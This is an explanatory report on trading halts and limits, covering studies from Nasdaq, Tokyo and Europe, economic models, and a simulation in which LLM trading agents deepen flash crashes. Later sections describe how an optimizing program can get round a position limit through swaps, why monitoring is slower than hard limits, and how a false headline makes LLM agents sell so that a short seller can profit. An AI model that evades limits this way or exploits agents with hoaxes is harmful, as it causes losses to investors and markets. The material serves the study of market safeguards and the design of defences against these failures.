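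Hautsch and Horvath were both at the University of Vienna. The Center for Financial Studies in Frankfurt published their working paper in one of its series. The center's funding body has large German financial companies as members, but it does not review papers in advance. The peer-reviewed version, *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019), reached the same overall conclusion.

### Tokyo's fixed thresholds

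*Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) compares shares under the same rule at the same time. The Tokyo Stock Exchange sets its thresholds in yen for each range of share prices. If the threshold is 30 yen for all shares between 1,000 and 1,500 yen, a share at 1,000 yen can move 3 percent before a pause, but a share at 1,500 yen can move only 2 percent. If bad news overnight pushes both down 2.5 percent, only the more expensive one has a pause, for a reason unrelated to how worried its investors are.

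The researchers used this distance to the threshold as an instrumental variable, one that changes the chance of a pause but should not otherwise affect later trading. Their data covered the 500 most valuable listed companies from January 2014 to March 2021. About 9 percent of the roughly 873,000 daily observations included a pause at the morning open.

Research on trading pauses found that they reduced volatility, narrowed spreads and helped price discovery. Traders posted orders against the direction of the move, which pulled the price back before trading began. On 13 March 2020, for example, orders for Toyota shares at 9:00 a.m. would have matched at 5,850 yen. Trading began nine minutes later at 5,926 yen, after the exchange had widened the permitted range three times.

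The benefits were largest for less frequently traded shares. They were smaller for very volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when a halt would be most useful. The method also relies on a share's price level not affecting later trading in some other way. That is debatable for spreads, because the smallest permitted price step is a larger percentage of a cheap share's price.

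The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public body, funded the work. Japan Exchange Group, which owns the exchange, supplied the data.

### Why Nasdaq and Tokyo gave opposite answers

| Halts studied | Comparison | Volatility afterwards | Spreads afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU venues, 2016 | Same share before the halt | Slightly lower | Slightly wider |
| London, 2014–15 | Same share before the halt | Jumped for a minute on reopening | Wider, then soon normal |
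| Nasdaq, 2010–14 | Similar moves before the rule existed | About twice as high | About 20 percent wider |
| Tokyo, 2014–21 | Shares at different distances from their thresholds | Lower | Narrower |

Kasahara and Yamada suggest that the Nasdaq comparison mixed the effect of pauses with the effects of other changes between 2009 and 2014, such as the spread of high-frequency trading. Hautsch and Horvath checked for such changes and found no significant difference in average spreads, trading volume or volatility between the two periods. But similar averages don't guarantee that traders would have reacted the same way to a sudden price move.

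The two studies also measured different things. The Nasdaq study compared a market that had a pause rule with one that had none, so its result includes any effect of traders knowing that a pause was possible. Every share in the Tokyo study was subject to the rule, so that study measured only the effect of an actual pause. Both results could be right if a rule makes traders nervous in advance but still helps once trading stops.

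The pauses were also quite different. Most of Tokyo's occurred at the morning open, before the day's trading began, and followed moves of only about 1.5 to 3 percent. Tokyo's pauses end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive, and half of them lasted three minutes or less. Nasdaq's pauses interrupted trading already under way and lasted five minutes. The Tokyo study is therefore mainly evidence about delaying an opening after overnight news, while a runaway program in the middle of the day is closer to the Nasdaq case.

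The time allowed for reopening may matter too. Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002), in *NASDAQ Trading Halts*, studied halts that followed company news. When trading resumed the same day after five minutes of quoting, spreads more than doubled and volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level. When it resumed the next day after 90 minutes of quoting, spreads did not change significantly and the effect on volatility was much smaller. The researchers thought traders had learned more in the longer period. Hautsch and Horvath instead suggested shorter pauses, because in their data the orders posted during a pause settled so quickly.

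The findings are more consistent on price discovery. The EU, Nasdaq and Tokyo studies all found that it continued or improved during a halt, and in all three markets traders could submit orders while trading was stopped. Guillaumie and colleagues also review older studies of daily price limits in Japan, Turkey and Malaysia, which found that those limits delayed price discovery or failed to improve it. A price limit forbids trading beyond a certain level, so the price may not reach the level it was moving toward until the next day.

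### Whether traders rush to beat the halt

Traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell faster as the price approaches the threshold, and so trigger the halt. This "magnet effect" would weaken the case for halts, because the prospect of a halt would cause some of the turbulence that the halt interrupts.

China's experience in January 2016 is the most cited example. A new rule that took effect on 1 January stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5 percent and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent. The index hit both thresholds on the first trading day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose 2 percent the next day.

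Guillaumie and colleagues suggest that investors may have sold quickly after the first pause because a further fall of only 2 percentage points would stop them trading until the next day. But the market was already under stress, and the rule lasted only four trading days. There was also no halt on 5 or 6 January, although investors knew the thresholds on those days too.

Hautsch and Horvath found statistical evidence for the magnet effect. In the half hour before a pause, volatility was higher than before the comparison moves, and trading volume also rose. However, spreads were already about 10 percent wider 45 minutes before the pause. The pause rule depended only on the last five minutes of prices, so traders could hardly have known that far ahead that a pause was coming. The paused stocks may have been trading in worse conditions that day than their matches.

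Brogaard and Roshak studied the same US pauses and reached a different conclusion, according to Guillaumie and colleagues' review. They compared stocks that already had the pauses with stocks that did not, which was possible because the SEC introduced the pauses in stages. They found no sign of a magnet effect. Extreme price moves became rarer and less severe, apparently because well-informed traders held back some of their orders as the price neared the threshold.

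The two results could be compatible, because Hautsch and Horvath observed only the moves that reached the threshold, whereas Brogaard and Roshak also observed moves that stopped short. If the rule prevents some large moves, those that still reach the threshold will be the more persistent ones. They would look worse than the average large move from before the rule, even if the pauses did no harm.

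The review lists three Asian studies that found a magnet effect, but their results differ on its direction. In Taiwan, prices accelerated clearly towards the upper limit and only weakly towards the lower one. In India, trading sped up near the lower limit but not the upper. The third study found the effect in South Korea. The Taiwanese and Indian studies concern daily price limits, which can trap an investor for much longer than a five-minute pause, so traders there have more reason to rush to trade.

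### The four US halts of March 2020

Falls in the S&P 500 triggered market-wide trading halts on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the global trade association for exchanges, studied these days using detailed records of trades and quotes. Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022) reproduces the WFE's release announcing the results.

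The WFE's researchers found that after the halts, on average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Just before the halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading, which is evidence against a magnet effect. The WFE's chief executive said the results showed that the halts had helped relieve the pressure. The WFE's members run the halts, so it had an interest in that conclusion.

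The researchers also compared stocks at the bottom of the S&P 500 with stocks just outside it and found no significant difference. Because the halts stopped trading in both groups, this comparison can test whether belonging to the index matters but not whether the halts worked.

Kodres read the same days differently in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, a commentary published by MIT's Golub Center for Finance and Policy. She observed that prices had fallen steeply and accelerated towards the threshold, and concluded that the magnet effect "is in play". She also quoted an account published by the New York Stock Exchange and co-written by Nicholas Brady of the Brady Commission. According to that account, on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7 percent mark for most of the rest of the day. On the other day, 16 March, it later fell almost twice as far.

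Kodres looked at the price, while the WFE's researchers looked at how aggressively people traded. Their observations could both be correct, because a price can fall faster without any rush to sell if buyers withdraw. An accelerating fall is also weak evidence of a magnet effect, because a fall that slows down at 6 percent never triggers a halt and so isn't in the sample. The WFE's finding is closer to a direct test, but it too covers only four days in a single crisis.

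Kodres still saw reasons to keep the halts. They may bring in buyers, and they give exchanges time to process trades and clearing houses time to check their members' finances and demand more margin. If she is right, a halt could help protect other institutions even if it did nothing for prices. Studies of volatility and spreads would not measure that benefit.

Research on other market-wide halts is also divided. Goldstein and Kavajecz concluded that the US halts of 27 October 1997 did not calm the market. Trading was harder the next day because many investors did not resubmit orders that had expired. In India, Chari and colleagues found benefits that lasted up to three days. Guillaumie and colleagues summarise both studies. The WFE also found that firms that had been willing to trade became more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after halts in single stocks. This finding, like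 the weaker results in Tokyo during market downturns, suggests that halts work better when the trouble is confined to one company.

### Effects on other venues and other shares

During the crashes of August 2015 and October 2016, a halt in one market seemed to disturb related markets that stayed open. European data show a milder effect when the same share trades on several venues. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when the main exchange halted a share, traders on smaller venues cancelled orders and mostly waited. Spreads there rose from about 40 to 110 basis points, while volatility fell by about 70 percent. The researchers called this a "hidden" circuit breaker. The FCA found the same pattern in London, where trading on other venues largely stopped during a halt.

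For a single share, traders appear to coordinate the halt themselves because they don't want to trade without the main exchange's price. Guillaumie and colleagues warn that this coordination might fail if no exchange were clearly the main one, and halts could then spread from venue to venue. The finding also gives little reassurance about different products whose prices depend on each other, such as exchange-traded funds and the shares they hold.

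Researchers have also studied whether a halt in one company's shares affects other companies' shares. In a study published through cemmap, a British research centre, Brugler and Linton compared halts on the London Stock Exchange with near misses, in which the price came within 1 percentage point of the threshold. After a halt triggered by a falling price, trading in the same share was worse than after a near miss, but they concluded that halts helped to stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares. They found that halts triggered by rising prices had no significant effect on the share itself. Cui and Gozluklu found that US halts could pass increases in volume and volatility to shares that were still trading, partly because some traders bet on several shares at once.

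If Brugler and Linton are right, a study that covers only the halted share will miss the main benefit. But price moves that nearly triggered a halt may also differ in other ways from those that did, since something stopped them before they reached the threshold.

### Faulty and strategic programs

None of these studies measures whether halts stop a malfunctioning program. They use records of prices and orders, which don't show why anyone traded. Knight's accident in August 2012 fell within the Nasdaq study's period, but it would be in the data only if it pushed a Nasdaq stock past its threshold, and even then it would look like any other sharp move. The FCA knew which types of firm were trading, but it combined all the firms of each type, which would hide a single faulty program.

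The researchers also removed many of the cases most likely to involve a program that resumes the same mistaken trading after every pause. We would expect such a program to cause repeated halts, but Guillaumie and colleagues left these out of their main results, and Hautsch and Horvath dropped pauses within two hours of another. They had good statistical reasons, because the effects of overlapping halts are hard to separate.

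The outcomes measured in these studies are also relevant to only one test of containment, whether prices recover. They don't show how much the responsible firm lost or whether its losses harmed anyone else.

Strategic programs are even harder to find in this kind of data. A sample of halts would not include spoofing like Sarao's or a program that deliberately stopped just short of a threshold. In a study like Brugler and Linton's, such a program might be in the comparison group as a harmless near miss.

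A direct test would need a list of known faults and records that identify each firm and program. Researchers could then check whether the faulty program was still sending orders when trading resumed, and whether its owner had used the halt to switch it off. Regulators hold some of these records. Guillaumie and colleagues called for research on how algorithms react to one another's errors as machine learning makes them more responsive to the market, but they could not tell one algorithm from another in their own data.

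## Theory: how limits change behaviour and how they add up

Economists also study halts with mathematical models, in which they assume what traders want and know, then work out what a halt would do. The results differ on whether halts help, mainly because the models' assumptions differ. Most of the models leave out the critics' worry that many firms could do damage together while each stays within its own limit.

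### How a halt can bring in buyers

In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, Greenwald and Stein (1991) base their case for halts on buyers' lack of information. A trader can send a market order, which trades at once at the best available price, or a limit order, which trades only at a stated price or better. Neither order lets the trader make the purchase depend on how much everyone else wants to sell.

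Suppose a fund has to sell 5 million shares and pushes the price from $100 to $90, while a patient investor thinks the shares are worth $97. If the investor places a market order, it might trade at $90, or at $99 if others buy first. A limit order at $90 caps the price, but it is most likely to trade if the fund has far more left to sell, and then the investor should have waited. Investors who dislike both risks stay away, and the price keeps falling.

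During a halt, the exchange can collect orders and show roughly how many shares are for sale and at what price they would trade. Investors who learn that a fund is selling 5 million shares and not 50 million can then buy. Subrahmanyam writes in *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the UK government, that a halt also gives customers time to meet margin calls, so brokers have less reason to sell the customers' holdings for fear of a default.

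The argument for trading halts assumes that the selling has little to do with what the shares are worth, that buyers with money are waiting, and that those buyers learn something during the halt. It fails if the sellers are right that the company is worth less, or if the usual buyers run programs that are also selling. Greenwald and Stein claim only that "properly designed" halts may help.

### How a halt can cause selling in advance

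The data on the magnet effect are mixed, but theory offers an explanation for it. In the model in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994), a possible halt leads traders to trade earlier than they otherwise would. Suppose an investor must sell by the end of the day and would get the best price by selling gradually. Selling everything now costs an extra 0.5 percent, while being locked in by a halt would cost 5 percent. Selling now is cheaper on average if the chance of a halt exceeds 10 percent. If many investors make the same calculation, their sales push the price to the threshold.

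The result depends on traders having a deadline, since someone who can wait until tomorrow has no reason to rush. Subrahmanyam's review also cites a 2001 experiment in which participants traded faster as the price approached a trigger. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares such downward spirals to bank runs. It calls circuit breakers the standard tool against them, but "ill-understood and understudied".

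Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a similar effect without giving anyone a deadline. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about what a share will pay at the end of the day. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. Without a halt, the price lies between the two groups' valuations, and the richer group has more influence on it. With a halt, the market closes for the rest of the day once the price has fallen by a set percentage. The effect on prices follows in four steps:

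1. After the market closes, an optimist who has borrowed can't sell, however bad the news, and might be unable to repay.
2. Optimists therefore repay all their loans by the time the halt begins.
3. With no one borrowing, the pessimists must be willing to put all their own money into shares. The price has to fall to their valuation, even if they own little of the total wealth.
4. Optimists can see this coming, so they start selling before the price reaches the threshold.

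For example, suppose the optimists have 90 percent of the wealth and value the share at $100, while the pessimists value it at $98.50. Without a halt, the share would trade at about $99.85. At the moment of a halt, it would trade at $98.50.

In the researchers' main example, trading stops after a 5 percent fall. When the price nears that threshold a quarter of the way through the day, it is as much as 1.2 percent lower than it would be without the rule. Daily volatility reaches 6 percent, compared with a peak of about 3.2 percent without the rule. Three-quarters of the way through the day, the price is at most 0.3 percent lower and volatility peaks at 4.5 percent. A tighter threshold narrows the typical gap between the day's highest and lowest prices but makes the price swing more within that gap, so whether the rule seems to calm the market depends on whether a regulator measures the gap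 or the swings.

This model shows the harms of halts better than their benefits because Chen and colleagues deliberately left out market imperfections. Every price change reflects news, and there are no mistaken orders for a halt to interrupt. They also assumed that a halt lasts for the rest of the day. The effect shrinks as the close approaches, which suggests a 15-minute halt would do less harm.

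Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) kept the magnet effect in the published version. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), they found that a halt leaves investors worse off overall when they trade mainly to share risk, but can leave them better off when they speculate irrationally, because it stops them from losing more.

Halts look better in models where traders have different information, as commentary from the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points out. Greenwald and Stein's assumptions fit an accident like Knight's fairly well, because a faulty program's orders contain no information about a company's value. Chen and colleagues' assumptions fit a market full of borrowers who know the threshold and plan for it. AI agents might plan for it more consistently than people do, which would strengthen the magnet effect.

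### Safe limits that add up to an unsafe total

Suppose 100 firms each run one AI agent, and a pre-trade limit lets each agent sell up to $100 million of shares in an afternoon. On a given afternoon, each agent has a 5 percent chance of selling the full amount and otherwise sells nothing. Every firm might reasonably consider its limit safe. Expected total sales are 100 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $500 million, whether or not the agents tend to act together.

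The risk lies in how far actual sales can stray from that average, which depends on the correlation between the agents' decisions. A correlation of 0 means that one agent's decision reveals nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always do the same thing. With *N* agents, a limit of *L*, a probability of selling *p* and a correlation of *r* between every pair, the standard deviation of total sales is:

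*L* × √( *p*(1 − *p*) × [*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*] )

The calculation goes as follows, in millions of dollars:

1. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of one agent's sales is 100² × 0.05 × 0.95, or 475.
2. If the agents are independent, their variances simply add up to 47,500. The square root is about 218, so the standard deviation is $218 million.
3. If the correlation is 0.5, each of the 4,950 pairs of agents adds another 2 × 0.5 × 475. The total variance is then 2,398,750, and the standard deviation is about $1.55 billion.

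| How the agents behave | Expected sales | Standard deviation | Chance that all 100 sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $500 million | $218 million | Practically zero |
| With a correlation of 0.5 | $500 million | $1.55 billion | Depends on the pattern |
| Always together | $500 million | $2.18 billion | 5 percent |

If the agents are independent, sales reach $1.5 billion on about one afternoon in 7,000. If they always act together, then on one afternoon in 20 they sell $10 billion, more than twice the size of the futures sale that preceded the 2010 flash crash. No agent exceeds its limit in either case.

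A regulator who knows only the average correlation between the agents' decisions cannot work out the chance of the worst outcome. Suppose the agents all copy a single decision on half of all afternoons and decide independently on the other half. The correlation is then 0.5 and the chance of a $10 billion sale is 2.5 percent, but other patterns with the same correlation give different chances.

Spreading the same trading over more firms barely helps if their agents remain correlated. If 10,000 agents each had a limit of $1 million, the most they could sell would still be $10 billion. If the correlation stayed at 0.5, the standard deviation would drop only from $1.549 billion to $1.541 billion. It would drop to about $22 million if the agents were independent.

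The limits still guarantee that sales can't exceed $10 billion. If the market could absorb only $2 billion in an afternoon, a regulator could guarantee safety by cutting each firm's limit to $20 million. The firms would then lose four-fifths of their permitted trading to prevent something that might be very rare. Without a regulator, a firm setting its own limit can't know what limits the other 99 have chosen.

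### Agents that share a model

High correlation may arise because many agents run on the same underlying AI model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that adding more agents does not reduce this risk. Both are Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, and they describe the work as preliminary.

They divide the harm each agent does into a part caused by a common shock, such as a flaw in the shared model, and a part specific to that agent. They then calculate the expected shortfall, here the average harm in the worst 5 percent of cases. In their example, an agent's own errors cause 0.15 units of harm on average. The common shock has a 3 percent chance and adds 1 unit to each agent's harm.

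With enough agents, individual errors average out to 0.15 per agent, but the shock hits all agents at once, so it does not average out. The shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst cases, so the average harm across the worst cases is 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75, compared with 0.18 across all cases. The researchers simulated up to 2,048 agents and got a worst-case average of 0.752, which confirms the algebra but does not test the assumptions behind it.

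The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that a shock harms the average agent by the same amount, however many agents there are. Banks have long used similar mathematics for loans that go bad together in a recession. The conclusion therefore depends on whether agents that share a model experience such a shock. A faulty update that the model's supplier sends to every customer would fit this assumption well. Ordinary market news fits it less well, because firms give the same model different data and instructions and hold different positions. If the news led half the agents to buy and half to sell, their orders would largely cancel out.

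Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their figures are only illustrations. They say the main obstacle to using their theory is measuring the common shock, since a firm may have seen one such event or none in its history. Their result shows that having many agents does not protect against a common fault, but it does not establish how likely that fault is.

Using different models may not be enough either. In another version of the theory, the agents share no model, but each reacts to the average behaviour of the others. If each agent adds a fraction λ of the others' average harm to its own, the total grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), the same formula as for selling that feeds on itself. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that λ is 0.1 in calm markets and 0.6 under stress. Average harm then rises from about 0.17 to 0.375 for all the agents at once. They call the rise in λ under stress a conjecture and cite an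 experiment in which language models copied others less than finance professionals had.

A fault can also spread widely through two kinds of contact between agents, even when each is limited enough to contain it alone. Suppose a faulty agent passes the fault to an average of 0.8 others through shared software. Because that average is below one, the fault dies out. Now suppose the agent also sends messages that persuade an average of 0.4 others to take the same harmful action. The combined average is 1.2, so the fault can spread to about 31 percent of all agents. A firm that had checked only its software links would have believed it was safe. This calculation assumes that an agent persuaded by a message can then spread the fault in both ways. If it can spread the fault only by message, the fault still dies out.

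Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, also argues that the danger to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how they are distributed, connected and governed. The framework includes the variety of models, the links between agents' trading and the concentration of infrastructure. It is largely untested, since its one empirical example examines market reactions to announcements about AI agents' abilities.

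### When a program plans around the limit

The agents in these calculations don't change their behaviour because of a limit, but an optimizer (a program that searches for the action that scores best on its goal) may. It searches for the best plan that stays within the known limit, and that plan may be just as harmful as the one it would have chosen without the limit.

Suppose a firm's trading program predicts a profit of $20,000 on every $1 million it bets on a company's shares, and it has enough money to bet $300 million. A position limit caps its holdings at $100 million but counts only shares it owns directly. The program can buy $100 million of shares and bet the other $200 million through swaps, which is worth doing as long as the swaps cost less than $20,000 extra per $1 million. If the shares then fall by half, the firm loses about $150 million, just as it would have without the limit.

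Economists call the $20,000 the shadow price of the limit, meaning the extra profit from loosening it by one unit. A higher shadow price makes more expensive ways around the limit worthwhile. Tightening a limit can therefore increase the effort that goes into avoiding it.

Economists found the same pattern in models of human traders. In another part of his 1994 paper, Subrahmanyam modelled a main market and a smaller one where traders could buy and sell the same asset. The prospect of a halt led some traders to switch to the smaller market, so prices became steadier in the main market and more volatile in the smaller one. His review also describes a model he published in 1997, in which well-informed traders place smaller orders to avoid triggering a halt. Dealers can then no longer assume that small orders come from uninformed traders, so they charge more for all small orders, and ordinary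 investors pay more even though no halt takes place.

Nagaraj and Lee reach a related conclusion about deliberate attackers. If an attacker's total effort is fixed, better detection of some attacks shifts that effort towards attacks that cause irreversible harm before anyone can respond. This depends on the effort being fixed, since an attacker who expected to earn less might give up.

Harm moves in this way only if the limit stops the program from doing something profitable, since a limit it would never reach changes nothing. There must also be another harmful way to make the profit, one that the limit does not measure and that costs less than it earns. The program must be able to find it, either by knowing the rule or by testing which orders get through. If swaps in the example cost an extra $25,000 per $1 million, the program would stop at $100 million and the limit would work.

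Changing what a limit measures can weaken the magnet effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a model in which the effect is weaker when a halt is triggered by volatility than when it is triggered by a price level. But an optimizer that knew the volatility rule could plan around it too.

A limit bounds the loss from even a very clever program if it caps something the loss requires, counts every way the program could get it, and is outside the program's control. An account with $10 million in cash that can't borrow, use derivatives or sell shares it doesn't own can't lose more than $10 million. But its trades could still move prices and hurt other people, and 100 such accounts could lose $1 billion together.

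Monitoring gives a weaker guarantee because it depends on speed. Nagaraj and Lee show that a monitor can keep a system safe only if noticing a problem and responding to it takes less time than the problem takes to grow out of control. If a faulty program buys $20 million of shares a minute and staff need five minutes to notice and stop it, the firm will own $100 million of unwanted shares. A hard limit of $50 million would stop the buying after two and a half minutes, even if nobody was watching.

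The researchers also prove that no amount of monitoring reduces the risk of instant, irreversible harm. They use this to explain why trading firms block oversized orders before they reach the market instead of trying to catch them afterwards. The proof applies fully to Everbright's purchases, which the exchange let stand, but less well to trades that an exchange can cancel, such as many of Goldman's in 2013.

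## Simulated markets: crashes caused by many similar AI agents

The calculations above assumed a correlation between agents. Researchers can instead show real language models the same news, record how they trade, and let a simulated market respond to those trades. Wang and Saxena (2026) did this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* with up to 800 agents and tested several checks. A few hundred agents were enough to crash the market after one false headline. The exchange's trading pause never started in those runs, but simple controls on the agents' own orders prevented nearly all of the fall.

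### How three language models traded

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model read a description of a small account and answered with one order to buy, sell or hold. The account held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil and could hold at most 600. Each description gave one of nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from −6 to +6 percent. The position was either new or already down 3 percent, and half the descriptions included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered each of the 108 resulting situations three times.

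When given the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. They sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Other bad news, such as a chief executive's resignation, had much the same effect on the two models the researchers tried it on.

Without a headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had just dropped 6 percent and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if the position was new, but sometimes sold if it was losing money. A model like Luna can therefore start a crash by reacting to news but can't deepen one by reacting to prices, while DeepSeek can do both.

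The models also read four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold everything after reading the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold after reading a 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House, sent from a hacked Associated Press account, and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna almost always held, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation.

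Gemini's caution about the 2013 tweet came mostly from recall of the real hack, which would not protect it against a new hoax. With the original wording, which named Barack Obama, it sold in only 28 percent of cases and often identified the hack. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96 percent.

### The price rule and the three shocks

The simulated market trades one share, worth exactly $100, for one hour in steps of one second. Each second, the price changes by:

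λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount

In calm conditions λ is $0.0004 per share, so a sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. After a volatile minute, λ can rise to five times that, to imitate the way buyers disappeared in the 2010 flash crash. "Value traders" counter the agents by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100 and selling at the same rate when it is above.

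Steady selling lowers the price until value traders buy as fast as others sell. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below the true value, so if someone sells 200 shares a second, the price should settle about $2.50 below that value.

Each agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, at its own moment in the cycle. Wang and Saxena chose 240 seconds because TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several language models debate each trade, took longer than that even in its fastest configuration. The simulated agents buy or sell with the probabilities measured in the first experiment, adjusted for the recent price change and their own gain or loss. They don't call a language model at each decision.

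Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks begins:

- **A false headline** about an SEC investigation reaches about 93 percent of the agents. By itself it lowers the price by 0.1 percent.
- **A small sell-off** of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent without any agents.
- **A large sell-off** of 220,000 shares over five minutes lowers it by 9.2 percent without any agents, about as much as in 2010.

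The researchers ran each combination 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5 percent below $100 as a flash crash.

### How the agents caused and deepened crashes

After the false headline, the market crashed in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 percent with 150, 92 percent with 200 and 100 percent with 300 or more. The results for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of DeepSeek's.

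So few agents were enough to crash the market because their orders were large and arrived quickly. If 200 agents sell everything within four minutes, they sell about 250 shares a second, which at a steady pace should lower the price by only about $3. But the shares arrive in blocks of 300, and each block moves the price more once the market has become volatile. With λ held constant, 200 agents caused no crashes. They also caused none when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, as execution programs usually do. In both cases, 400 agents still crashed the market every time.

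In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the headline, dropped to about $91 as the orders arrived, and recovered within minutes. On average, such a headline cost the investors who owned the agents 5.2 percent of their holdings. Someone who had bet that the price would fall before posting the headline would have profited without hacking any of the agents.

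DeepSeek agents that reacted to falling prices caused or deepened crashes without any false news. During the small sell-off, 300 DeepSeek agents turned a 2.6 percent fall into a flash crash in 94 percent of runs. During the large sell-off, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 percent, and 800 deepened it to 23.7 percent. Luna agents made no difference to either sell-off.

The findings about price reactions are less certain than those about the headline, because each measured probability came from only nine answers. To check how much this affected the results, the researchers repeatedly redrew the answers at random. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the large sell-off still reached between 15.8 and 18.1 percent in most redraws. But the share of small sell-offs that 800 Gemini agents turned into crashes ranged from none to all, so the original figure of 92 percent is unreliable.

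They also checked whether a table of probabilities was a fair substitute for a live model. In this test, Luna made a separate decision for each agent in the ten minutes after the headline, using the simulated prices produced by the agents' sales. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the table.

The large sell-off worsened, reaching 35.9 percent, when 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, because they could sell sooner as prices fell.

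### Which checks worked

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that a broker or an agent's developer could install outside the language model, where its output could not override them.

The first is an automatic freeze that stops new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three times its normal one-minute standard deviation within one minute. By a rough calculation from the model's settings, that is only 15 to 20 cents on the $100 share, so two agents selling together could trigger it. The second combines two hard limits, which are a position limit of 300 shares and a rule that stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position. The third, corroboration, prevents an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it.

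They also added a version of Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), the US system of price bands and trading pauses. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Check | False headline | Small sell-off | Large sell-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no checks | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| LULD only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic freeze only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
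| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze was the best single control because it removed the agents' contribution to both sell-offs and most of their contribution after the headline. With hard limits alone, 6 percent of the headline runs still became flash crashes, because agents sold before they had lost anything. Corroboration worked perfectly against the headline because the simulated hoax had no second source. When corroboration failed for half of the 400 agents, 88 percent of runs crashed. Real hoaxes may also pass a source check, as the Emulex release did when a genuine newswire distributed it.

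None of these controls stopped the original 9.2 percent fall, because the large seller was not one of the agents. They only kept the agents from adding to it.

LULD did not pause trading in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because its price band is based on a five-minute average that falls with the price. If the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, for example, the average is $96.80 and the bottom of a 5 percent band is $91.96, just below the price. LULD also did not pause trading in 1,500 runs with the real hoaxes. In the large sell-off, it paused trading about twice per run, which reduced the damage but did not remove it.

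The example shows how narrowly a fall can miss triggering a pause. The actual LULD reference price updates in steps, so the real band would lag slightly more than the simulated one, and some of these falls might trigger a pause. But the simulated market is about as thin as the market for a small company's stock, which would normally have a 10 percent band, so a pause would be even less likely.

This simulation is the best available evidence for the critics' claim that agents can do harm together while each stays within its own limits. A sale of 300 shares, worth $30,000, would pass almost any broker's pre-trade limit. The simulation also supports the defenders, because the controls that worked were simple. They acted on prices and positions, and worked whichever model was making the decisions.

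All the agents in these tests had the controls. If some brokers declined to install them for fear of losing customers, a large enough group of their agents could still crash the market on its own. A broker with many agent customers is better placed than any one customer to prevent this, since it can freeze all their orders at once.

### Stopping an agent or selling its position

A firm can limit an agent's losses by stopping it from trading or by selling its holdings. The hard limits in the simulation stopped agents from trading after a 3 percent loss. When the researchers replaced them with stop-loss orders, which sold the agents' holdings after the same loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half.

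The simulated crashes follow the same selling loop as the 1987 crash, in which each sale triggers others. The 400 agents held 120,000 shares between them. In a calm market, every 100 shares sold lowers the price by 4 cents, so selling them all at once would lower it by $48. The effect of each sale grows as the market becomes more volatile. All 150 large sell-offs ended in collapse even with the automatic freeze on, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

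On a real exchange, a fall this sudden would trigger an LULD pause, although the stop-loss orders would still be in place when trading resumed. Real investors also choose different thresholds, or none, which would spread out the sales. The figure of 400 in 450 is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of how often such a collapse would happen.

A single investor may still prefer to sell, because if the company really is in trouble, a halted agent leaves its owner holding a falling share. The researchers tested this by making the share's true value drop by 8 percent. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value, and investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1 percent of the new value.

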